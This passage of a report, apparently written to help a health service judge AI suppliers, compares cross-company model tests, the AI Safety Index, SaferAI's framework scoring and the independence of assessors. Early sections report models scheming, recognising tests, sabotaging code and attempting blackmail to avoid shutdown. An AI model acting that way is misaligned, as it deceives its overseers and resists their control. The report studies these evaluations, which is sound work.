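One or two scenarios can dominate such an average, so OpenAI also counted the scenarios in which each model never or rarely schemed. It found almost no difference between the two companies' models. Some models detected that they were being tested, which makes even that result hard to interpret.

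In Anthropic's staged test of hidden sabotage, the result again depended on the choice of measure. Claude models succeeded more often, mainly because they were better at long tasks in general, but o4-mini looked relatively effective after adjustment for general ability. The raw success rate is more useful for judging how much damage a model could do, and the adjusted rate for judging whether it is unusually good at sabotage. In other scenarios, every model, from both companies, would attempt blackmail to avoid being shut down if it had a clear opportunity and a strong incentive.

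### Bias in both directions

When a company builds a test by looking for its own models' faults, the test makes those models look worse than a rival's. This applies to the conversations about conflicting instructions and to the scheming scenarios, almost all of which OpenAI developed against its own smaller reasoning models. But a company trains its models to follow its own policies, so a test based on those policies makes them look better. OpenAI's choice of StrongREJECT questions could have had this effect, since Anthropic trains Claude on different rules. Nobody outside the two companies can easily tell which bias was larger.

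Anthropic's tests had their own problems. Most ran the models through text-based software that went against OpenAI's advice on using its API, which may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. Some also relied on a feature OpenAI doesn't offer to outside users, so other testers couldn't fully repeat them. Claude models did much of the scoring, which could have favoured answers written in Claude's style.

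Knowing which way a test is biased helps in weighing its result. Anthropic found o3 better aligned than its own Opus 4 on most dimensions, which is more convincing because the software may have handicapped o3 and Claude models were among the judges. The poor result for o4-mini is less certain, because the same handicap could explain part of it. OpenAI's correction in Claude's favour on jailbreaks is also credible, because the uncorrected scores made OpenAI look better.

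### What the exchange achieved

A rival developer's safety staff have more experience of testing large models than most outsiders, and they bring different ideas about what could go wrong. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for whistleblowing and other odd behaviour that OpenAI doesn't normally make a priority, and OpenAI said this was a useful check in unfamiliar areas. Anthropic said the testing had helped it improve its own tools. But there were probably fewer complete surprises than the publicity implied, since OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems OpenAI was already working on.

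The timing made the exercise less useful to buyers. Both companies tested only models that were already public, so no result could have delayed a release. OpenAI had also launched GPT-5 in early August, weeks before the reports came out, and said the new model did better in several of the areas where Anthropic had found faults. Anthropic hadn't tested GPT-5 in the exercise, so readers had only OpenAI's word for those improvements.

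The exchange was also voluntary and covered only two companies, both of which gain if the public believes that developers can check one another. Each knew the other was about to publish a report on its models, which gave both a reason to be accurate, because the other could check the details, and a reason to be polite. heise noted that the two teams praised each other. The reports contain enough unflattering detail that a cover-up seems unlikely, but politeness could still have influenced which results went into the summaries.

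Access could end at any time. Techzine (2025) reports that shortly after the tests, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access in a dispute over its terms of use, although both companies said the dispute was unrelated to the tests.

### Attempts at a repeat in 2026

No second mutual exercise is publicly known. The two companies came close to agreeing on one, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* relays that report and gives the proposed terms. Under a legally binding agreement, each company would have had API access only to the other's released models and would have promised not to keep the other's data. The arrangement would have been firmer than the one in 2025, but neither company could have used it to find problems in the other's models before launch.

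Ehsan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the deal reached the contract stage and then collapsed. He sees the collapse as an example of a trap that no voluntary safety agreement can escape. One failed contract is weak evidence for such a general claim, particularly as the same two companies had completed an exchange of tests a year earlier. It does show that a buyer can't count on such tests happening every year.

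Other cooperation has continued. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the work had been going on for several weeks (Kitson, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, 2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies want to launch their own standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027. Common standards could fix some of the problems of 2025, such as incompatible software and graders, if the companies also agree to publish results for one another's models.

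Developers have also tested rivals' models without an exchange. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, another project with Apollo Research, found problems in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 as well as in o3 and o4-mini. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., July 2026), whose authors include Anthropic staff, described agents from several developers sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Such testing doesn't need the rival's consent, but the tester doesn't get relaxed filters or a reply from the rival's experts.

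Anthropic has also released Petri, an open-source tool in which AI agents act out situations to test other models. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a second version, from January 2026, with 70 new scenarios and results for more recent models. The health service could hire someone to run Petri on the models in all three bids with the same settings. If one of the bids uses an Anthropic model, the judge model should come from a company that isn't bidding.

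## Grading companies from documents and surveys

Supplier C's bid to the health service cited an expert ranking of AI companies. The experts behind such rankings mostly read what the companies publish, send them questions and turn the answers into marks. These rankings can cover matters that no test of a model would reveal, such as who may stop a release. But the marks depend on what the experts count and how they weight it, and careful assessors have ranked the same companies in different orders.

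### How the AI Safety Index reaches a grade

The AI Safety Index comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has long pressed for strong action against catastrophic AI risk. The institute's staff and an outside panel produced the Summer 2026 edition in six steps.

1. Choose the companies. Staff consulted a public leaderboard of AI models on 11 April 2026 and included at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. They kept DeepSeek for one more edition, although it had no top-ten model at the time.

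2. Choose the indicators. Each indicator is a topic on which companies can differ, such as whether outsiders test a model before its release. The 37 indicators fall into six domains. Two are new, covering how a company responds to serious incidents and how it handles military use.

3. Gather evidence. Staff collected public documents, benchmark results and news reports up to 3 June, and emailed the companies a survey of 35 questions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

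4. Summarise it. Grading sheets set out the evidence on each indicator, company by company. On biological and chemical risk, for example, the sheet describes the expert testing of Claude Opus 4.7 in detail and has "Not Mentioned" under DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral.

5. Grade. Seven reviewers, mostly academics, gave each company a letter for each domain within their own expertise. They judged companies against a fixed standard rather than against one another, and decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered.

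6. Average. The letters convert to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. A domain score is the average of the reviewers' grades, and the overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

The domains count equally but contain between four and ten indicators each, so some indicators affect the overall score much more than others. If a reviewer gives all the indicators in a domain equal weight, each of the four on governance makes up about 4.2% of the overall score, and each of the ten on information sharing about 1.7%. Those ten include whether the company answered the Institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Someone could favour both actions and still doubt that they show how well a company informs the public.

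The Institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't see how far the reviewers disagreed. This matters when scores are close, as with Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba (0.87), which are effectively tied. Even in a domain that all seven reviewers graded, one reviewer raising Alibaba's grade by a full letter would add about 0.02 to its overall score, enough to put it ahead.

### The grades by domain

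| Company | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 |
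| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 |

Risk Assessment covers how thoroughly a company tests its main model for dangerous capabilities. Reviewers praised OpenAI for the breadth of its tests and Anthropic for its work on models that scheme or automate AI research. They also found that no company had run a human uplift trial on its main model. In such a trial, researchers give one group access to the model and compare how far it gets with a harmful task against a group without access.

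Existential Safety, which concerns plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, received the lowest grades. The three leading companies did better than the rest because of their research and their support for outside researchers, but reviewers found that none of them had an explicit strategy.

Current Harms is the domain closest to the health service's concerns. It combines safety benchmarks, user privacy, publicly reported incidents and military use, among other things. Meta came fourth overall but did worse in this domain than Alibaba and Z.ai. xAI received an F after reports that people had used its Grok model to "nudify" others, including minors.

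The Current Harms grades may not treat every company alike. Counting reported incidents tends to penalise companies with more users and press coverage, since both produce more reports. Military use is an indicator for all nine companies, but the Institute acknowledges that reviewers explicitly weighed it only for Anthropic. The Institute also says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had dropped earlier bans on military work, and that xAI and Mistral were seeking defence partnerships.

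### How the ranking changes with the weights

The domains are weighted equally, but a buyer could reasonably choose other weights. OpenAI's published letter grade is no higher than Anthropic's in any domain, and Google DeepMind's is no higher than OpenAI's in any. Therefore, no set of domain weights can reverse the order of the top three based on the letter grades alone.

The letter grades are less precise than the scores because the Institute rounds down. Anthropic's 2.66 appears as a C+, although it is much closer to the 2.7 of a B-. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a C+ in Risk Assessment, but the Institute reports that OpenAI was ahead. That lead must be smaller than 0.4, the gap between a C+ and a B-. Given the two companies' overall scores, OpenAI could overtake Anthropic only if Risk Assessment made up at least about 57% of the total, which is more than most buyers would give it.

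The middle of the table is much less stable. The next table shows four companies' scores recalculated from their letter grades, with C- worth 1.7, D+ 1.3, D 1.0, D- 0.7 and F zero.

| Company | Six equal domains | Without Current Harms | Current Harms at half the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1.05 | 1.12 | 0.91 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 0.48 | 1.09 |
| Z.ai | 0.57 | 0.34 | 1.02 |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

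Dropping Current Harms lifts xAI above both Chinese companies. Giving that domain half the weight lifts both Chinese companies above Meta. To find where Alibaba passes Meta, let w be the weight on Current Harms, with the other five domains sharing the rest equally:

- Meta: 0.7w + 1.12(1 − w)
- Alibaba: 1.7w + 0.48(1 − w)

The two are equal when w is 0.64 ÷ 1.64, or about 39%.

Rounding makes these results approximate. Averages of the letters are lower than the published scores, which are consistent with a switch anywhere between about 38% and 49%. xAI's rise is likely but not certain, because an F can stand for any score below 0.7. xAI is sure to pass both companies only if its F in Current Harms stood for less than about 0.3.

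A health service worried about what patients will experience has good reason to give Current Harms half the weight, and a regulator concerned only with how companies prepare for catastrophic risks has good reason to leave it out. They would disagree about whether xAI is ahead of Alibaba even though they used the same grades. Either choice is fair if the buyer makes it before seeing the bidders' grades. Supplier C already knows its grades, so it could easily find weights that make it look good.

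### SaferAI's 65 criteria

SaferAI's study covers much less material than the Index but examines it more closely. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies only on the safety frameworks they had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul, whereas an earlier SaferAI rating had used every public document. The researchers narrowed the scope partly because large companies publish more, which could raise their scores even if they don't manage risk better.

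Their 65 criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four dimensions of equal weight:

- Risk identification covers how a company finds risks, including ones nobody has thought of yet.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept and which measurements would show that it has reached the limit.
- Risk treatment covers safeguards, security and monitoring.
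- Risk governance covers who decides and who checks.

One criterion is whether the framework defines the most risk the company will accept for each kind of harm. A company could express this limit as a number of deaths from biological weapons or an amount of economic damage from cyberattacks.

One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then checked all 780 scores for consistency between companies. Scores range from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary), and a firm promise scores higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". Unlike the Institute, SaferAI published the quotation and reasoning behind every score, so a company that disagrees can point to the exact passage.

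| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Median of all 12 | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
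| Best existing practice | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

No company scored above 50% in any dimension. For the bottom row, Stelling and colleagues combined the highest scores that any company achieved on each criterion. A company that matched all of them would get 54%, three times the median. Most companies could therefore improve a great deal by adopting practices that other companies already use.

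The other 46% covers work that no company had described fully. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and none scored above 10% on looking for unfamiliar kinds of risk. The researchers describe their standard as aspirational, so Anthropic's score of 34% means it is far from the practice of older industries, not that two-thirds of its safety work is missing.

Anthropic ranks first mostly because of its governance score, while OpenAI is ahead on identification and analysis. OpenAI would rank first if the weight on governance fell from 25% to below about 19%. The study scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, which the company replaced with version 3 in February 2026.

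The bottom of this ranking can mislead too. Cohere came last with 8%, but six companies that had made the same promise in Seoul, including Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), had published no framework and so don't appear. A buyer who saw only the table might think Cohere had done worse than Mistral.

The Index puts Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta, but Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point above Google DeepMind. They explain that Meta's framework describes specific threat scenarios and that Google's relies more on discretionary wording. The Index's grades support this explanation, because the gap between the two companies is smallest in the Safety Frameworks domain, where Google DeepMind has a C and Meta a C-. Most of Google's overall lead comes from other areas, such as its tests, benchmark results and disclosures.

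### What reviewers of documents can't see

The companies control most of the evidence. The Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company does little or just discloses little. It doesn't grade companies on how well they protect their model weights because they rarely publish the details.

A company can also attract criticism by being open. Only OpenAI disclosed that its outside tests finished after broad internal use, and the Institute then recommended that it assess internal risks earlier. The advice is sensible, but a company that tests just as late without disclosing it will not receive the same criticism. The health service should ask every bidder whether its outside tests finished before broad internal use, and treat a refusal to answer as worse than an unflattering answer.

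Reviewers also have to take official statements as true, because neither the Institute nor its panel can inspect the companies. In an example from Stelling and colleagues, xAI promised in its framework to share test results but released Grok 4 without a model card. A reviewer who scored only the promise would have credited xAI for a disclosure it hadn't made.

Safety culture is even harder to grade. It includes whether an engineer feels able to delay a launch and whether managers listen to bad news. Reviewers had almost no evidence about whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some concluded that there was little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation. Staff who are afraid to speak up don't file reports, so the absence of complaints doesn't support a good or bad grade.

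Benchmarks leave out much of the harm. One reviewer called the Current Harms domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". The Institute lists AI-associated psychosis, self-harm and effects on education among the harms that are difficult to count or attribute, and suggests treating benchmark performance as a minimum. A health service would want to know most about psychosis and self-harm, and it will have to test for them itself.

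### Chinese companies and open-weight developers

American companies often explain their safety work in voluntary public documents. Chinese companies answer more to regulators. National rules require them to file their algorithms, assess security before deployment and label AI-generated content, with fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. Some technical standards are officially voluntary, but regulators use them to judge whether a company has obeyed the binding rules. A Chinese company may therefore have done much safety work that never appears in a published framework.

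The Institute tries to correct for this by giving reviewers a summary of Chinese law and standards for each domain, along with summaries of the relevant rules in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois. These summaries are only background, and each reviewer decides how much credit a legal duty deserves. The Institute admits it isn't obvious whether companies are more likely to keep their own promises or follow draft government standards.

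Giving reviewers a summary of national rules helps only where there are relevant rules to describe. According to the Institute, no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. The summary therefore gave reviewers little to credit in Risk Assessment, where all three Chinese companies got an F. All three are subject to the same national laws, but their grades differed in Safety Frameworks. DeepSeek got an F, while Z.ai and Alibaba, which reviewers had credited with dedicated safety teams, each got a D-.

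How much credit a company deserves for meeting a legal duty depends on what the grader wants to know. A security assessment protects the health service's patients equally well whether the law required it or the company volunteered it, but a voluntary one is better evidence of how the company will behave where no law applies. To compare similar documents, the service could ask a Chinese bidder for the assessments it has filed with its regulators, and American bidders for whatever they have filed under California's law.

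Some developers outside China also disclose little. The French company Mistral came last in the Index. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral objected that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers decide how to adapt a model and which controls to add. Mistral has a point about safeguards, since customers can add their own filters, but they can't write the developer's risk assessment or whistleblowing policy. IBM's transparency score also shows that open-weight developers can be very open about their work.

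### When two rankings agree

Suppose Supplier C points out that it also did well in SaferAI's study. That result would not be fully independent confirmation of its good result in the Index, because the two share material. The four indicators in the Index's Safety Frameworks domain are SaferAI's four dimensions, and SaferAI gave the Institute its underlying evidence, although the Institute's reviewers did their own scoring.

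The two sets of assessors could therefore repeat the same mistake. If SaferAI overlooked a passage in OpenAI's framework, the Institute's reviewers might never see it either. Among the five companies covered by both assessments, both rank Anthropic's framework first, OpenAI's second and xAI's last. This agreement is decent evidence that different people read the same material in a similar way, but weak evidence that the material is complete or that the companies do what they wrote.

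The Index's record of technical safety research also builds on a tracker called AI Lab Watch, and several of the Index's benchmark results come from Stanford. A buyer who averaged the Index with those sources would count some of the evidence twice. Agreement between the Index and a different kind of evidence, such as FAR.AI's jailbreak tests, would mean more, because those tests didn't depend on anything the companies had written.

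### Promises, disclosure and conduct

SaferAI scored what companies promised. Wang and colleagues looked for public evidence that companies had kept their White House commitments, and gave OpenAI 83% and Apple 13%. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores only what companies disclose.

| Assessment | What earns marks | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's study | Specific written promises about managing risk | Anthropic, 34% | Cohere, 8% |
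| White House study | Published evidence of keeping a promise | OpenAI, 83% | Apple, 13% |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Disclosing facts about a model and its use | IBM, 95 out of 100 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 |
| AI Safety Index | Promises, disclosure, tests and incidents together | Anthropic, 2.66 out of 4.3 | Mistral, 0.33 |

For the White House study, two researchers separately gave each company a yes or no on 30 indicators, using only what the company had published. They agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest. Two people answering at random would have agreed about half the time. OpenAI satisfied 25 indicators, Anthropic 24 and Google 23, so a single disputed decision could have changed the order at the top.

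Some companies earned marks without doing anything. The highest average score, 92.2%, was for a promise to label AI-generated sound and images, which many companies met because they made no models that produce either. The eight companies that made such models averaged 83.9%. Every company also earned a mark for taking part in an information-sharing forum, because all of them belonged to the same government consortium.

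Wang and colleagues gave companies credit for steps towards a promise even when their other conduct worked against it. Meta earned the mark for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. In the AI Safety Index, a reviewer called Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues" and cited a jury finding of $375 million. The evidence for the first study ended in 2024, so Meta's record may have changed since then. The assessors were also asking different questions, because Wang and colleagues looked for steps towards a promise while the Index reviewer considered Meta's broader record on child safety, which a parent would probably care about more.

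The researchers published every score with its justification, so readers can catch errors. For example, the paper gives the average for protecting model weights as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Since 11 of the 16 companies scored zero and none scored above 66.7%, the average can't be higher than 20.8%, so 17% is the figure to use.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. A company earns a point for disclosing a fact, whatever the fact is. For example, a developer that disclosed enormous energy use would get the point, while one that used little energy but kept the figure secret would not. IBM's score of 95 therefore means that outsiders can learn a lot about its models, but it doesn't measure how hard those models are to jailbreak.

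The measures can rank the same company very differently. OpenAI came first of 16 on the White House promises, but it was in the bottom two of the six companies that the transparency index has scored in all three editions. OpenAI and its competitors could each truthfully quote the result that suits them.

Transparency scores also vary with how much companies take part in the assessment. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) records that seven companies wrote their own reports for the index and the researchers wrote the other six, including those for Anthropic, Alibaba and xAI. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports and engaged more scored considerably higher. Their effort may have raised their scores, or companies with more to disclose may have been more willing to take part.

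### The case for grading

Grading companies can prompt them to disclose new information, which even people who distrust the grades can use. For the 2024 transparency index, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Every company that had also been scored in 2023 disclosed something new, and three developers earned about half their points from new disclosures.

Detailed marks also make it harder for companies to make excuses. Stelling and colleagues argue that when one company commits to a measure, others can't easily call it impractical. If a bidder tells the health service during negotiations that it would be impractical to describe an executive risk officer's role in its framework, the service could point out that Anthropic's framework describes a similar role in detail.

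The Future of Life Institute openly aims to create reputational pressure. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies. He has an interest in believing so, but a study cited by Wang and colleagues offers some independent support for the idea. The researcher interviewed people at 11 companies and 14 civil society groups about an older ranking of technology companies, and found that it gave campaigners clear information they could use.

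Pressure can also lead companies to make promises for show, a risk that SaferAI's researchers acknowledge. This risk is greatest when assessors score only what companies write. Companies can stop cooperating too. The share of companies that agreed to submit a transparency report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). xAI didn't return the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026, though it had for earlier editions.

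Repeated grading can show whether a company is improving, provided the method stays the same. The average transparency score fell by about 17 points in 2025, partly because the researchers had changed the indicators and made several harder to satisfy. A specific disclosure that a company has stopped making is better evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

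The AI Safety Index has similar limits. Scores improved for six of the seven companies graded in both the Summer 2025 and Summer 2026 editions. Google DeepMind rose from 1.76 to 2.01 and Meta from 1.06 to 1.32, while xAI fell from 1.23 to 0.65. But DeepSeek went from an F to a D and back to an F in three consecutive editions, and its safety work seems unlikely to have improved and collapsed within a year. Changes in the indicators, the panel or the evidence could have affected its grade.

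A buyer can learn more by following one commitment through successive documents. Stelling and colleagues report that a draft of xAI's framework contained specific limits on dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's limits on cyber tests. The final framework, published that August, no longer contained those limits. Before renewing a contract, the health service can compare each bidder's framework with earlier versions.

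## Access, payment and independence of assessors

Anyone can compare two published versions of a safety framework, but most deeper assessments need the company's cooperation. The company decides how much of its system an assessor may see, and sometimes pays for the work. When a bidder cites an assessment, the health service should ask what the assessor could examine and what the assessor stood to gain or lose from the result.

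### Four levels of access

| Access | What the assessor can do | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Use it as a customer does | The product had a particular weakness on that day |
| Programming interface (API) | Send thousands of requests to a named version with chosen settings | One model fails more often than another under those settings |
| Version with safeguards relaxed or removed | See what the model does when nothing intervenes | How much harm the safeguards hold back |
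| Internal documents and staff | Read unpublished results and question the people responsible | Whether the company did what it says, and who decided |

The health service could do the first kind of test itself. A nurse who gets the assistant to recommend a dangerous dose has proved that the product can fail. If she gets 50 refusals instead, she can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the answer, and the supplier may change either one soon afterwards.

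API access allows a proper comparison, and FAR.AI used it for its jailbreak leaderboard. But the tester still can't switch off the filters the developer runs on the API.

Testing products without their safeguards can reveal differences between two that perform equally well with them. Suppose, with invented figures, that Products X and Y each give harmful answers to 2% of test requests. With the filters off, the rate is 4% for X and 40% for Y. The health service may later need to loosen the filters because they block nurses' questions about overdoses. At worst, that could double X's rate of harmful answers and multiply Y's by 20.

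Assessors with inside access can see evidence that no test of a product would produce. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, Anthropic gave it a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* (2026) explains that Anthropic's report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests of AI research ability and monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. METR could question that evidence, but Anthropic chose which documents to share.

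In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar agreements almost two years earlier, according to *US government agency to safety test frontier AI models before release* (2026). An executive order then created a voluntary framework for examining new models before release, which WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes as concerned with cybersecurity. Because a cybersecurity test would not help the health service judge the assistant's advice on medicines, a bidder who says "the government tested our model" should explain which risks the testers studied and whether they could remove the safeguards.

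### When openness makes a company look worse

Unequal access can reverse a ranking. Suppose Company A has five serious faults and Company B has ten. A gives auditors internal access, and they find four of its faults (80%). B allows only API tests, which find two of its faults (20%). A reader who counts published faults will conclude that A is twice as bad as B, although A has half as many faults.

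Anthropic risks being marked down when it publishes outside reviews. In its *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), METR's main disagreement was over how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment was. METR thought the model might have behaved differently because it recognised the tests. It also pointed to some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected more remained undetected. A careless grader could count these findings against Anthropic while finding no fault with a company that had never shown anyone such a report.

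Openness can also make a company look better than it is, because the company learns about faults in time to fix them before the next public test and often chooses which subject the reviewer will examine. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Anthropic's deployed models was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic released the report with one review by its own staff and another by METR. Those reviews are useful evidence about that risk, but a salesperson could easily present them as outside approval of the company's safety in general.

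A buyer can avoid both errors by ranking bidders only on tests for which they all gave the same access. It can also give bidders credit for granting access, as long as it counts that credit once, under governance, and not in the robustness score.

### Who pays the assessor

An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to keep the developer happy. Supporters of competing private auditors think reputation will limit this problem. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best*, an opinion piece, argues that no developer will want an auditor known to be slow, incompetent or expensive, and that the government could take away the licence of any auditor that did biased or shoddy work. But a developer in a hurry may also prefer an auditor known to be lenient, and a lot would therefore depend on how often the government checked the auditors' work.

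An experiment in pollution control supports the worry. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay their own auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the regulator instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) found that these auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. The regulator made these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone.

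An assessor can depend on a developer without taking money from it. A research group whose reputation rests on inside access could lose standing if the company withdraws that access, as Anthropic did with OpenAI's special access in 2025. In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute added questions about companies' ties to their outside evaluators, which should make these ties easier to compare.

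### Who controls publication

Companies have good reasons to see a report before the public does. They can correct factual errors and remove details that would help an attacker. Letting them block the report's conclusions is much more serious, because readers would then see only the assessments the companies liked.

Anthropic withheld much of the evidence behind METR's October 2026 assessment, but METR disclosed this. For the February risk report, METR recorded that Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions. METR also tried to mark each conclusion that drew on non-public evidence, so readers can tell which ones they have to take on trust.

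Published disagreement is fairly good evidence that the assessor was free to disagree, but the company may still have kept a harsher review private. The health service should therefore ask each bidder to list all the outside assessments it commissioned in the past year, including unpublished ones, and to provide the publication clause from each contract.

### Gray Swan's ties to OpenAI and to its own product

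Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, co-founded Gray Swan. He joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and later became chair of its safety and security committee. In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest of 24 models to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding. The health service should ask Gray Swan whether Kolter still holds both positions and what part he plays in the tracker.

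Favouritism would be difficult in the contests, because participants attack models without knowing their names. It would be easier in the choice of benchmarks, which Gray Swan's own researchers write. OpenAI's model also came well ahead of Google's and xAI's in FAR.AI's separate tests, so Kolter's position is unlikely to explain OpenAI's strong results. His position could still matter where OpenAI's and Anthropic's results are close.

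Gray Swan also sells defences, which raises a different problem. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest model to break in the November contest, with 11.4% of attempts succeeding. On 2 December Gray Swan added prompt injection results for a version of the same model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet". Cygnet is Gray Swan's own product, so the company is testing its own fix for a weakness it publicised. Gray Swan can also see its private test items, but other developers cannot.

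Gray Swan responds to such concerns with an independence policy, which it publishes with its methodology. It also promises to publish every result, and the Cygnet label shows readers whose product it is. A buyer should still leave Cygnet out of any ranking until someone else has tested it with items that Gray Swan has never seen. One entry's conflict of interest doesn't make the other results worthless.

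The December update also mentions a "Meta credit" on the reward hacking benchmark. If Meta helped build or pay for that benchmark, readers comparing Meta's models with others would need to know what it contributed.

### Assessors who advise or campaign

SaferAI helped the Abu Dhabi company G42 write its safety framework and later gave that framework a score above the median. Accountants call this a self-review threat, because people tend to approve of work they helped produce.

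The scores could be unfair to other companies even if every scorer was honest. A framework written with SaferAI's advice will probably use the concepts in SaferAI's criteria, while another company might manage the same risk equally well but describe it differently. Because SaferAI published its reasoning, a sceptic can check G42's marks one by one. The scorers used an absolute scale, so a buyer can remove G42 without changing any other company's score.

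The Future of Life Institute is an advocacy group. Its AI Safety Index gives companies credit for endorsing the 2025 superintelligence statement, which the Institute itself organised. The Institute says in its defence that an outside panel assigns the grades, but its staff still choose what the panel considers. A buyer who disagrees with the campaign can ignore the endorsement indicator and use the rest of the evidence.

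Such ties matter most when a conclusion rests on one assessor's judgement, and much less when a rival assessor can repeat the test or when the result goes against the original assessor's interests.

### Anthropic and outside evaluation

Anthropic has published more outside criticism of itself than most developers. But in an October 2026 article for Just Security, an online forum on law and security, law professor Evelyn Aswad raised questions about how the company handles independent evaluation.

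Anthropic publicly supports outside scrutiny. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, it writes that independent evaluation of safeguards is becoming more important as AI grows more capable. It credits CAISI and UK AISI with having "materially improved the security of our systems", and encourages more companies to work with them.

Anthropic also argues there that such partnerships work best when the technical teams collaborate closely. This is probably true if the aim is to find and repair faults. But testers who have spent months helping a company improve its safeguards may find it harder to tell the public that those safeguards are still inadequate. The people who advise on a repair should therefore not be the only ones to judge whether it worked.

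### What companies did with outside findings

An independent assessment protects the public only if someone acts on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Stephen Casper and three colleagues in November 2026, examines whether this happens.

They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about leading AI models. The researchers then narrowed these down:

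- 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could pose a credible safety hazard, judged by developers' own published frameworks.
- 179 of the 211 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.
- 154 of the 179, or 86%, had no specific and proportionate company response on the public record.

For a response to count, the company had to document a specific step, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly link it to the finding. Only 25 findings received such a response. The researchers found some policy response from governments to 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

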